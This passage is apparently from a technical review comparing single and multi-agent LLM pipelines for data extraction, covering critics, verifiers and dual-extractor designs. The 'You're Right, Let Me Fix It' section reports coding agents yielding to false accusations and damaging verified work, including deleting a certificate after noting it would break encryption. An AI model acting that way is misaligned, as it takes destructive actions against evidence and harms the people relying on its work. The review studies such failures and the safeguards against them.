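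On the three models whose single agent missed some defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that carried an explanation. The gain was significant on two of the three models after correction for multiple tests. The team also raised more false alarms, but showing each agent the requirements assigned to the others reduced those false alarms on the two Claude models.

In an exploratory test, Liu ran the single agent three times and flagged a requirement if any run had flagged it. On the two Claude models, this beat the team on balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on defective items and accuracy on sound items). A developer who can make three checking calls should therefore try three full checks before dividing up the schema.

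Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, mostly of reasoning, coding and agent tasks, suggests that this choice of baseline often matters. Five of the studies compared teams with both a single model's answer and a combination of several independent answers, usually a majority vote. The teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did not beat the combined answers. In most of those 53, the team's lead over the single answer was small enough to be noise.

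When the single model had the same amount of a resource as the teams, such as thinking tokens or steps, the teams trailed by 1.2 percentage points on average, which is close to a tie. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the average does not represent research on multi-agent systems as a whole. Majority voting also works best when there is one short answer to compare. Records with lists need a program to match corresponding entries before the vote.

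### What a message can and cannot carry

There is also a theoretical argument for using one model. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) base it on the data processing inequality from information theory. Processing a document can discard or rearrange information about the answer but can't create any, so a summary that an agent writes from the document alone can't contain more information about the answer than the document does.

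In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message that an agent writes from C. Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A reader of C could write the same message M and then answer from it using whatever rule the next agent uses. The best possible reader of C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible reader of M.

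In the company example, suppose the extractor passes on only "revenue: 398.1". An editor without access to the annual report can't recover 412.6 from that message, however capable it is. If the editor has the report, it has both M and C, and the inequality puts it at no disadvantage. The same is true of a critic that rereads the source. Neither agent has new information about the document, so any improvement must come from using the same text better.

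The argument also assumes that the single model makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook passages and misread tables, and another pass or a shorter extract can help them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the theorem therefore can't predict whether debate or repeated sampling will do better with the same number of tokens, so this has to be measured.

Tran and Kiela compared a single model with teams of agents on questions that require a chain of facts, such as which city a person's employer is based in. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen3 30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. The main team, called Sequential, had a planner, a series of workers and an agent that combined their results. In the debate team, two agents answered separately and criticised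 each other's answers before another agent gave the final answer.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

These accuracies are averages over the four models and two sets of questions. A limit of 100 tokens was too low for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single model was the most accurate system or statistically tied with it, and it used fewer thinking tokens than the teams. At the highest limits, the debate team came within one percentage point of the single model, so the results support the claim that a single model is no worse than a team more strongly than the claim that it is clearly better.

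The case against teams also depends heavily on the Sequential design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that its steps amount to one model refining its work in a single line of thought rather than communication among agents. When he leaves it out, the teams go from an average of 0.7 percentage points below the single model to 0.2 points above it.

At the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly only when working alone and 72 only when working as the Sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single model did. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single model had missed, but the team also strayed from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final output.

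Tran and Kiela predicted that teams would catch up if the single model could no longer use its context well, and tested this by damaging the input to Qwen3 30B. With 70% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the Sequential team did clearly better than the single model, and it also did better with 70% masked. With 30% replaced or masked, the single model still led. It also led when Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, though by less than with clean input.

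Random replacement resembles a very bad scan, but few people would try to extract a record from a document with 70% of its text corrupted. The test with added sentences is closer to extracting from an ordinary annual report, where the right figure sits among similar ones for other years and subsidiaries. That second test gives little support to the idea that a team handles such documents better than a single model. However, the questions did not involve filling a schema, and none of the teams had a critic that checked values against a source passage.

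Dividing the evidence among agents can do much more harm. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five Llama 3.1 8B agents each saw only part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while one call with all the evidence was correct 92.5% of the time. In only 6% of cases did all five agents share all the evidence that only they had seen. The model is small and the task was artificial, but a developer who gives each agent a different part of a filing faces the same difficulty whenever a field depends on several parts.

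### A wider test of six multi-agent systems

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent in a common test environment, BenchAgent. All used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring on ten benchmarks of maths, reasoning, reading, programming and following instructions. According to the paper's June 2026 abstract, "at most one of six" systems beat the single agent, measured by average accuracy in a single run with each benchmark weighted equally. The one exception, EvoAgent, led by a margin within the noise of that run.

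The later version has three runs of 3,302 questions each. EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, led in every run and averaged 79.7% correct, compared with 76.7% for the single agent. The other five trailed by 1.7 to 8.8 points. About 65 of EvoAgent's 101 additional correct answers per run came from one set of reasoning puzzles, so its lead is less general than the average suggests.

The benchmark closest to extraction is DROP, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. The single agent scored 90.2% on DROP, while EvoAgent scored 94.5% and used a third fewer tokens. Four of the other systems were within about a point of the single agent, and the AutoGen workflow was 6 points behind. The teams' larger losses were on other benchmarks, particularly maths. The DROP results may not carry over to records with hundreds of fields, because each DROP question has one short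 answer.

The comparison matched step limits within each agent run but not total tokens. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and still scored lower overall. Two other systems used about a third as many tokens as the single agent, so they might have done better with an equal budget.

Fu and colleagues used ChatEval's records to compare the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 maths problems. Discussion turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into correct ones, which lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points.

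The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, files and several tools. In one run with GPT-4.1, three of the six systems beat the single agent. Jarvis, which plans a task and delegates its parts, scored highest, at 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6%. With Qwen3 32B, all six scored lower than the single agent. Extraction from a document already in hand needs little planning of this kind, but a project that must first find its documents may benefit from it.

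### Results with newer models

Success rates differed little in a matched test with models from 2026. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a pair of agents, a planner and an executor, on 729 tasks in business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8% of the tasks at $0.80 per task, and the single agent completed 72.7% at $0.56 per task. With Claude Opus 4.6, success rates were almost identical (78.8% and 78.7%), and the pair cost 16% more. The second agent was a planner, so this test doesn't show what a critic would have added.

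Finding the right passage is closer to extraction, and the simpler system did better at it. *PRISM* (2025) compared a single-path pipeline with an agentic one at ranking passages from financial documents, using GPT-5 mini with the same prompt and examples for both. The single-path pipeline scored about 0.07 higher on a 0-to-1 measure that rewards putting relevant results near the top. The agentic pipeline was better at choosing documents but about 0.14 worse at choosing passages within them. An extractor given the wrong passage can copy a figure accurately and still fill the field with the wrong value, and a critic given only that passage is unlikely to catch the error.

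## Tests of the critic and the editor on their own

Comparing a team with a single model doesn't show which agent caused the difference. When the conversing teams in the Scope3Trace study overwrote correct values, for example, the critics may have objected wrongly or the other agents may have given in too easily. Some experiments separate these causes by testing what one role does to an existing answer.

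### A critic that can only delete

The simplest critic is a filter, which can delete extracted items but not replace them. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues tested one in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, using 75 research abstracts from BioRED, a collection annotated with relations between genes, diseases and chemicals. In the first phase, a model receives an abstract with a list of its entities and extracts the relations between them. In the second, a critic prompt presents each relation with the text and asks whether the text explicitly supports it. The critic labels each relation correct, negated, speculative or incorrect, and only those labelled correct are kept. For example, the extractor produced "metformin treats patients" from a sentence beginning "Metformin is not recommended for patients", and the critic deleted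 it.

Assi and colleagues do not report recall after the critic for the larger models. The recall figures marked ≈ are estimates based on the number of correct relations, which can be calculated from precision and the number of wrong relations.

| Model | Right relations | Wrong relations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, no example in prompt | 57 → 39 | 1,089 → 452 | 0.050 → 0.079 | 0.090 → 0.062 | 0.064 → 0.070 |
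| Llama 3.2, one example | 59 → 52 | 395 → 234 | 0.130 → 0.182 | 0.094 → 0.083 | 0.109 → 0.114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 162 → 154 | 261 → 232 | 0.383 → 0.399 | 0.257 → ≈0.24 | 0.307 → ≈0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 52 → 35 | 68 → 37 | 0.433 → 0.486 | 0.082 → ≈0.06 | 0.138 → ≈0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 39 → 22 | 31 → 11 | 0.557 → 0.667 | 0.062 → ≈0.03 | 0.111 → ≈0.07 |
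| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 → 20 | 95 → 7 | 0.331 → 0.741 | 0.074 → ≈0.03 | 0.122 → ≈0.06 |

The paper highlights the last row, where precision rose to 74.1%. To get there, the critic deleted 88 of 95 wrong relations but also 27 of 47 right ones, so F1 fell by about half. F1 rose only for Llama 3.2, and then by less than 0.01. (Another table in the paper gives different precision figures for Llama, 0.182 before the critic and 0.307 after it, which contradict the ones here.)

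A filter can never raise recall, because it adds no right items. It raises precision if it deletes a larger share of the wrong items than of the right ones. F1 is twice the number of right items divided by the number extracted plus the number in the reference, so it rises only when

share of deleted items that were right < F1 / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking, 23% of the deleted relations were right and the limit was 6%. For Llama with one example, 4% were right and the limit was just over 5%. An extractor with an F1 of 0.90 has a higher limit, 45%, but leaves the critic far fewer wrong items to delete.

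Deleting the relation was a poor fix for many of the errors in this test. The models often found a real relation but labelled it "results in" instead of BioRED's "Positive_Correlation", and the scoring counted that as wrong. An editor could have changed the label. Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped more than the critic did. It removed 694 of Llama's wrong relations without reducing the number of right ones, whereas the critic removed 637 and lost about 18 right ones.

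Filters made of ordinary code can be more selective. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches malware reports to a public catalogue of attack techniques and uses a program to check whether each report contains the evidence that a technique requires. The program removed 25 wrong matches and 3 right ones. Right matches made up 11% of the deletions, below the limit of 15%, but F1 rose only from 0.306 to 0.310.

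A pipeline can also try again to fill fields whose values were deleted. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, had Qwen3 32B quote a passage for every value it extracted. A program looked for the quote in the document, and a separate model judged whether the quote supported the value. The pipeline set values that failed either test to null, then prompted again for only the missing fields. When the researchers checked 60 reviews by hand, they found that verification had often removed correct values, especially where the evidence was spread over several sentences. Assi and colleagues saw their critic make a similar mistake when a long aside separated the subject of a sentence from its verb. Both results suggest that a critic limited to explicit support in one short passage will tend to reject correct values when the evidence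 is spread out. That is a risk for any pipeline that accepts only values a verifier has approved, including *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts data from clinical trials.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested verifiers on personal attributes that models had extracted from conversations. With a stricter prompt that warned about over-generalising and thin evidence, Qwen3.5 27B caught 76% of the unsupported attributes, up from 47%. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also wrongly flagged about 44% of the good attributes, up from about 27%, and would delete them if used as a filter. The paper instead suggests that a later step could keep or soften wrongly flagged attributes.

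### A critic that also corrects

A grader that can replace values isn't limited in this way. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) tested one on contracts from CUAD, a public collection that lawyers have annotated with details such as the parties, dates and governing law. The grader received the extractor's full input and its answers. It scored each field from 0 to 1 and supplied a new value where it flagged a likely error. The grader's values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the extractor's. On cases the researchers classed as hard, the figures were 76.6% and 61.1%.

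The grader agreed with the extractor on 86.3% of values, so it changed 13.7% of them, for a net gain of 7.2 points. If every change either corrected a wrong value or spoiled a right one, the grader corrected about 10.5% of all values and spoiled about 3.3%. If some changes replaced one wrong value with another, it spoiled fewer.

Han and Jalagam think the grader did better because checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one. A stronger model or a better prompt could also explain the gain. Repeating the extraction with the same model and prompt could not, because it should score 73.3% again on average. The paper does not name the models behind these figures or report a control that uses the grader's model and prompt without the extractor's answers.

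Because of this result, Han and Jalagam added a retry for fields that the extractor had left empty, with the values it had already found included in the prompt. One retry raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.81 with Google's Text-Unicorn and from 0.82 to 0.84 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old models. A retry without the earlier values might well have raised F1 as much, but they didn't test this. The models' answers varied between runs even at temperature zero, so a second attempt would fill some gaps by chance, and filling only empty fields leaves the existing values unchanged.

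A newer model gained almost nothing from a similar check. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, used GPT-5.2 to extract observations from 199 synthetic nursing transcripts into a schema of 193 concepts. A second call received the transcript, the schema, worked examples and the first answer, with instructions to remove unsupported items, correct schema violations and add observations that were clearly missing. F1 rose from 80.27% to 80.36%. Judging by the published precision and recall, the second call added a net of about four correct values, out of roughly 2,700 in the reference, and left the number of wrong values unchanged.

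Adding worked examples to the first prompt had already raised F1 by three points. Correcting a mismatch in the format of the concept numbers could have raised it much more. The reference sometimes wrote these numbers with a leading zero ("03" instead of "3"), which accounted for 147 of the 485 values the system appeared to have missed. The auditing model could not have discovered the mismatch from the transcript or the schema, but a line of code in the scoring program could have fixed it.

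### Reflection and the number of records

A higher record count doesn't show that extraction has improved, because the added records may be wrong. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 papers from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A fixed workflow produced 158 records. An agent that retried when its output failed simple quality rules produced 165, and adding a language model to reflect on the agent's results brought the count to 168.

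The lists produced with and without the model's reflection differed little. Both contained the same 161 pairs of paper and dataset, with four more pairs appearing only without reflection and seven only with it. If the four were right and most of the seven were wrong, accuracy fell while the count rose. The researchers had no reference answers and ran each version once, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference of three records. They acknowledge that the extra records need checking and treat the count as a secondary result. They mainly wanted to know whether reflection makes an agent's behaviour easier to inspect and control.

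One of their logged cases shows how a critic can pressure an extractor to add records. When the extractor found no datasets in a paper on the mathematics of decision processes, the rules scored the result 0.10 and triggered two retries. Both came back empty. The paper's title suggests pure theory, so the empty list was probably correct. If a critic treats every empty field as a defect, an extractor that is more likely to change its answer on a retry will eventually invent a value.

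### A financial critic without the answer key

In 2024, researchers reported that a critic improved Llama 3's answers to numerical questions about financial reports by about four to five points. They ran the critic only on questions the model had got wrong, as in some early work on self-correction. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, Tan, Seng and colleagues (2025) used the same prompts on every question.

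The test covered 1,600 questions from two datasets, TATQA and FinQA, whose answers often require calculations on figures from tables and text. Tan and colleagues did not name their two models but described one as a leading open model with 70 billion parameters and the other as a leading closed model. The critic reviewed each answer and sent comments back to the agent that had written it.

| Method | Open model | Closed model |
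|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| With critic | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| With revised critic | 69.1% | 79.3% |
| With calculator | 77.7% | 82.6% |
| With critic and calculator | 73.7% | 77.7% |

The critic changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The revised version first decides whether to keep or change an answer. If it decides on a change, the original agent checks both answers against the question again before choosing one. This prevented the loss but raised the score by less than a point. The calculator helped much more with the open model, because it recomputed the sums in the answer with code. Putting the original critic before the calculator lowered the score by four to five points, so the critic was damaging answers that the calculator alone would have got right.

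### How editors respond to a false objection

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, measured how often agents give in to false objections, though they tested coding agents rather than extraction systems. Their benchmark has 365 tasks, such as configuring a web service or fixing a calculation. Each scored run starts from work known to be correct, which the agent either inherits with its history or completes and verifies itself. The agent then receives a message blaming that work for a later problem. The files contain evidence supporting the work, but the fact that would settle the question is in a remote system the agent can't reach. The safe response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

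The researchers ran the test on fourteen models from 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax M2.7) of runs, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed later events, such as connections to a website, and counted failures. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement security certificate existed and that removing the current one would disable encrypted connections, then removed it.

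Agents therefore did not always act on evidence they had seen. In 11.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence for leaving work alone and then damaged that work. These runs were more than half of all its damaging runs. How the accusation reached the agents also mattered. When it was part of the project's own instructions or notes, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. An editor usually receives a critic's objections in the same way, as part of its task.

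Three safeguards reduced the damage in tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four agent programs. The simplest was a written rule requiring the agent to have new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work.

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written evidence rule | 13.2% |
| Block on destructive actions until the agent cites evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
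| Same block, active only when the agent appears to be giving in or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

All the accusations in these tests were false, so the tests didn't measure whether the safeguards also make agents reject valid objections. The rates probably overstate the danger for an editor in structured extraction, since it can usually reopen the document and settle the dispute. Cases with an ambiguous filing are closer to the benchmark, because the text may support both readings.

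The opposite failure is an editor that never changes an answer. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model decided which papers belonged in a medical review, then used extra information to reassess the 22% where its decision was uncertain. It changed none of its decisions, so the second look neither introduced nor corrected any errors.

Rechecking a critic's objections against the source can reverse many of them without helping, even when each reversal requires evidence. Working with clinical notes, Fox and colleagues added a second check of facts that their critic had flagged as missing. The check could withdraw a flag only by quoting the fact from the note, and it withdrew 79 of 299 flags. The critic became no better at telling flawed notes from clean ones, although the check accounted for about a third of the added cost per note.

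### Detection and repair in terminal agents

Most studies report only the combined effect of detection and repair. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured the two separately for ten models working at a command line. The benchmark's 89 tasks, such as completing a mathematical proof so that it compiles, again do not involve extraction. Language-model judges identified when each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official test to see whether the solution was right before the agent checked it.

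The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. Their first round of checks detected 61.4% of wrong solutions on average and passed 90.3% of right ones. They repaired only 49.4% of the errors they had detected. Passing the checks was also weak evidence that a solution was right, because only about half of the solutions that passed were right.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Right at the end |
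|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their errors, which is consistent with other work on verification, but they were about three times as likely as the weaker models to repair the errors they found. Across the ten models, final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the repair rate. Repair may be easier in extraction, where the right value often appears a few lines from the wrong one, but none of these studies measured detection and repair separately for that task.

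The first check also accounts for only part of the improvement. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the initial error rate by the detection and repair rates gives a gain of 19 points, but accuracy rose by 29. The model must have fixed some errors that its first check missed, probably by running more tests. An extraction agent has fewer such tests, because misreading a document doesn't produce an error message.

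### The rates in the break-even condition

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives another set of rates for the break-even condition. In this study, a reviewer could reject a model's answers to 100 problems and send them back for revision. Accuracy was 52% without review, 58% when the model reviewed itself, 64% with a reviewer from another model family and 52% with a weak reviewer. The published significance tests fit only one split of the changes, in which self-review corrected nine answers and spoiled three, and the reviewer from another family led to twelve corrections and no spoiled answers.

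For tests that allow a direct estimate, the table gives the correction rate (wrong answers made right), the corruption rate (right answers made wrong) and the ratio needed to break even.

| Test | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Ratio of the two | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Jalagam, all contract values | 73.3% | 27–39% | 0–4.4% | at least 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Han and Jalagam, hard cases | 61.1% | 40–48% | 0–5.0% | at least 9.6 | 1.6 |
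| 100 problems, self-review | 52% | 19% | 5.8% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 problems, reviewer from another family | 52% | 25% | 0% | not defined | 1.1 |
| Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.5, first check only | 49.2% | 37% | at most 8.5% | at least 4.4 | 1.0 |

The GPT-5.5 row shows the worst case, in which every false alarm causes damage. The financial critic isn't in the table because Tan and colleagues report only that its changes were roughly balanced. Its accuracy fell slightly, so its ratio must have been just below what it needed, which was about 2.2 for the open model and 3.8 for the closed one. The filters have no correction rate, and the false-accusation tests measure only what happens after a false alarm. If a safeguard cut the share of false alarms that cause damage from 42% to 13%, a critic could raise about three times as many false alarms for the same harm, provided the editor still accepted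 valid objections.

Every test in the table began with an accuracy below 75%, and none establishes the 19-to-1 ratio of correction rate to corruption rate needed at 95% accuracy. At that accuracy, even with the highest correction rate estimated for the contract grader across all values, 39%, the corruption rate would have to stay below about 2%. The test with twelve corrections and no corruptions started with only 52 correct answers, too few to confirm such a low rate, because a true corruption rate of 5% would leave all 52 intact about 7% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, a developer would need to run the critic and editor on about 150 correct values and find none corrupted.

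## Two independent extractors and human review of their disagreements

An editor that acts on criticism can replace correct values with wrong ones, and this matters more as extractors improve. Some developers avoid the problem by having two agents extract the same fields without seeing each other's work. A program then compares the two records. It puts matching values into the final record, flags mismatches as doubtful, and sends them to a person or another agent. The comparison doesn't change any values, so it can't overwrite a correct one.

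Medical researchers already do this by hand for systematic reviews, which collect the results of all the studies on a question. Two people usually extract the data separately and then settle their differences.

Suppose two extractors read the company report from the opening example, and one returns revenue of 412.6 while the other returns 398.1. Because the values differ, a reviewer checks the report, where the right figure is easy to find. But if both extractors leave out the seasonal workers and return 1,830 employees, the values match and nobody checks them, so the method depends on the extractors making different errors.

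### What agreement is worth

Let b be the share of values that both extractors get right and s the share on which both return the same wrong value. They agree on a share b + s, so the share of agreed values that are wrong is

s / (b + s)

If two extractors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of values and both are wrong on 1%. If the two wrong answers match a fifth of the time, the extractors give the same wrong value on 0.2% of values (s), and about 0.2% of the agreed values are wrong. If the extractors instead tend to fail on the same values, they might both be right on 85% of values and give the same wrong value on 4%. Each is still right 90% of the time, but about 4.5% of the agreed values are wrong.

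| Per 1,000 values | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Same wrong value | 2 | 40 |
| Different values, sent to review | 188 | 110 |
| Agreed values that are wrong | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy if review settles every mismatch correctly | 99.8% | 96.0% |

With perfect review, the final error rate is s. Shared errors also shorten the review queue, so a developer can't tell from more frequent agreement between the extractors alone whether the records have improved.

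Running one model twice is the cheapest way to get two extractions, but probably the worst. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-5.6-terra twice on 200 Slovak court descriptions of drink-driving. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the status of the driver's licence, kappa was 0.90 between the two runs but only 0.51 between the model and the reference answers. For the reason for the police check, it was 0.67 and 0.12. Agreement between GPT-5 and gpt-5.6-terra was much lower than between the two runs on both fields (0.41 and 0.20), so using a second model would have flagged many more doubtful values.

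### EviSearch

*EviSearch* describes a system built around disagreement between extractors. The system fills a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials, with columns that include treatments, patient characteristics, survival and side effects. Its agents use Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own hardware.

One extractor works from the whole paper, and the other searches for the pages it needs. A reconciling agent submits the values they agree on. Where they differ, it reads the pages they cite before deciding. A verifier sees only the cited pages. It must work out its own answer before comparing it with a candidate value, which should make it less likely to approve a value just because it looks plausible.

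| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 89.01% |
| Search agent alone | 92.27% |
| Whole system | 91.70% |
| Search agent, with random cells reviewed | 93.47% |
| Whole system, with flagged cells reviewed | 95.22% |

Without human review, the whole system was 0.57 points less accurate than the better extractor, the search agent, alone. The paper acknowledges that the system's advantage is in tying values to their sources and choosing what to review.

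An earlier version of the paper gave a different impression. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system scored 91.3%, compared with 81.7% when the same model read the PDF directly and 84.1% for GPT-4.1 working from parsed text. The full system used 4.3 times as many tokens as the direct reading. Neither baseline was the search agent on its own. If the search agent was as strong then as it is in the newer results, most of the nearly ten-point lead over direct reading came from a better extractor, not from reconciliation.

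The main reason to use a second extractor is that its disagreements with the first show a reviewer which cells to check. The system flags 15.6% of cells, or about 21 in a table of 133. About 27% of the flagged cells contain an error, and these make up 40% of all cells with errors. A reviewer who checks only the flagged cells would therefore find five or six errors in a typical table and miss about eight.

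Random review finds far fewer errors. Checking 15.6% of the search agent's cells at random should find 15.6% of its errors, which adds 1.2 points and gives the 93.47% in the table. To reach 95.22% that way, the reviewer would have to check about 38% of the cells, almost two and a half times as many. But random review is a weak baseline, because a reviewer could instead concentrate on columns known to be difficult, which also needs no second extractor.

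The 95.22% figure also depends on the reviewer correcting every error they see. Real reviewers will miss some, but this affects the comparison less than one might expect. If they corrected only half the errors in either queue, the totals would be about 93.5% from reviewing flagged cells and 92.9% from reviewing random ones. A bigger threat is that reviewers will change correct values to wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the flagged cells are already right, and a reviewer who made this mistake in 5% of those would lower the total by almost 0.6 points.

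The test covers only one disease, and some of the smaller differences may not be real. Claude Opus 5 scored the answers without being told which system had produced them, and no expert judged every cell. An audit found that 0.8% of the reference values contradicted the pages they cited, which is more than the gap between the search agent and the whole system.

### What to do when the verifier disagrees

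EviSearch also tested two policies for how much power the verifier should have. Under the agreement-gated policy, the system could not admit a value that the verifier had failed to reproduce. Under the provenance-gated policy, the reconciling agent received the verifier's answer as information, and the system could still admit such a value but marked it and sent it for review.

| Effect of the verifier's rejections, two runs pooled | Agreement-gated | Provenance-gated |
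|---|---|---|
| Values dropped, as a share of all cells | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of dropped values that were correct | 53% | 50% |
| Cells corrected | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| Cells made incorrect | 0.34% | 0.34% |

Of the values excluded because the verifier rejected them, 53% were correct, so these rejections were about as accurate as a coin toss. The deleting critics described earlier had the same weakness, and having the verifier answer before comparing its answer with the extractor's didn't fix it. A verifier that sees only the cited pages will also fail to reproduce a correct value if the extractor cited the wrong page.

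The second policy halved the number of dropped values. According to the paper's table, it also raised the share of cells corrected from 0.26% to 0.38%, an increase of a little under half, although the paper claims that it corrected "twice as many cells". In 1,000 cells, the verifier's readings would correct about four and introduce errors in about three, so even the better policy barely changes accuracy.

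The second policy mainly helps the reviewer choose what to check. Under the first, every admitted value carried the verifier's mark of approval, so the mark was no help in choosing. Now a missing mark means that another agent read the cited pages and did not get the same answer. The reconciling agent is now instructed to investigate such discrepancies, and not to take the verifier's failure to find a value as evidence that the value is absent.

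### Two models that criticise each other after disagreeing

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler design on prostate cancer trials. In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, Khan, Ayub and colleagues (2025) had two models that are now old, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, each extract 23 variables. (A living review is updated as new studies appear.) The researchers developed the prompts on five publications and tested them on 17 others, which gave 391 pairs of answers.

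GPT-4 Turbo and Claude agreed on 342 answers (87%), and 94% of those were right. On the 49 where they differed, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreement was a good sign of error. On the five publications used to develop the prompts, 99% of the agreed answers were right, so a developer who set a review policy from those papers would have trusted agreement too much.

The two models' errors were also far from independent in these results. Each model alone was right about 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of values. Even if they always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, only about 1.4% of agreed answers would be wrong. The actual figure was 6%. Some of the excess may come from mistakes in the reference, which make two correct models appear to share an error.

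After a disagreement, each model received the other's answer along with the source and had to verify it. After this cross-critique, the models agreed on 25 of the 49 answers, and 76% of those 25 were right. Comparing that 76% with the earlier 41% and 50% overstates the improvement, because it leaves out the 24 answers on which the models still differed. On those, GPT-4 Turbo was right only 18% of the time and Claude 45%. Over all 49, cross-critique gave GPT-4 Turbo about three more correct answers and Claude five or six.

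Cross-critique can also save reviewers time. If a person settled all 49 disagreements correctly, about 20 of the 391 answers would still be wrong, and accuracy would be about 95%. If the person settled only the 24 disagreements left after critique, the six wrong answers on which the models had newly agreed would also remain, and accuracy would be about 93%. For a review that will guide treatment, avoiding 25 checks does not seem worth six more errors.

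### The same design with newer models

Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, used newer models but a smaller sample. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both extracted 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients (384 fields in all), at a total cost of $3.22. Both models were fully correct on 315 fields (82%).

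The published count of agreements is 342 (89%), but it leaves out the 15 fields on which both models were wrong. These fields matter for this method because reviewers don't see wrong answers that match. Depending on how many of the 15 fields had matching answers, between 88% and 92% of the agreed answers were fully correct. Many of the rest were incomplete, such as a mean without its range.

The abstract's main claim is that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the relevant categories in the paper's results table add up to 339 (88.3%), as do the separate figures for the six groups of fields. The difference is large enough to change the conclusion, because GPT-5.2 alone was fully correct on 328 fields, and a reviewer who always picked the better of the two answers would gain only 11 more.

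A reviewer can also correct answers instead of just choosing between them. The two models received different grades on only 26 fields, and correcting all of those would bring the total to 341. On another 43 fields, both answers were wrong or both were incomplete. Some of these pairs probably differed in content and would also have been flagged, but the results don't show how many. An orthopaedic resident graded the answers knowing which model had produced them.

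### Agreement means more for some fields than others

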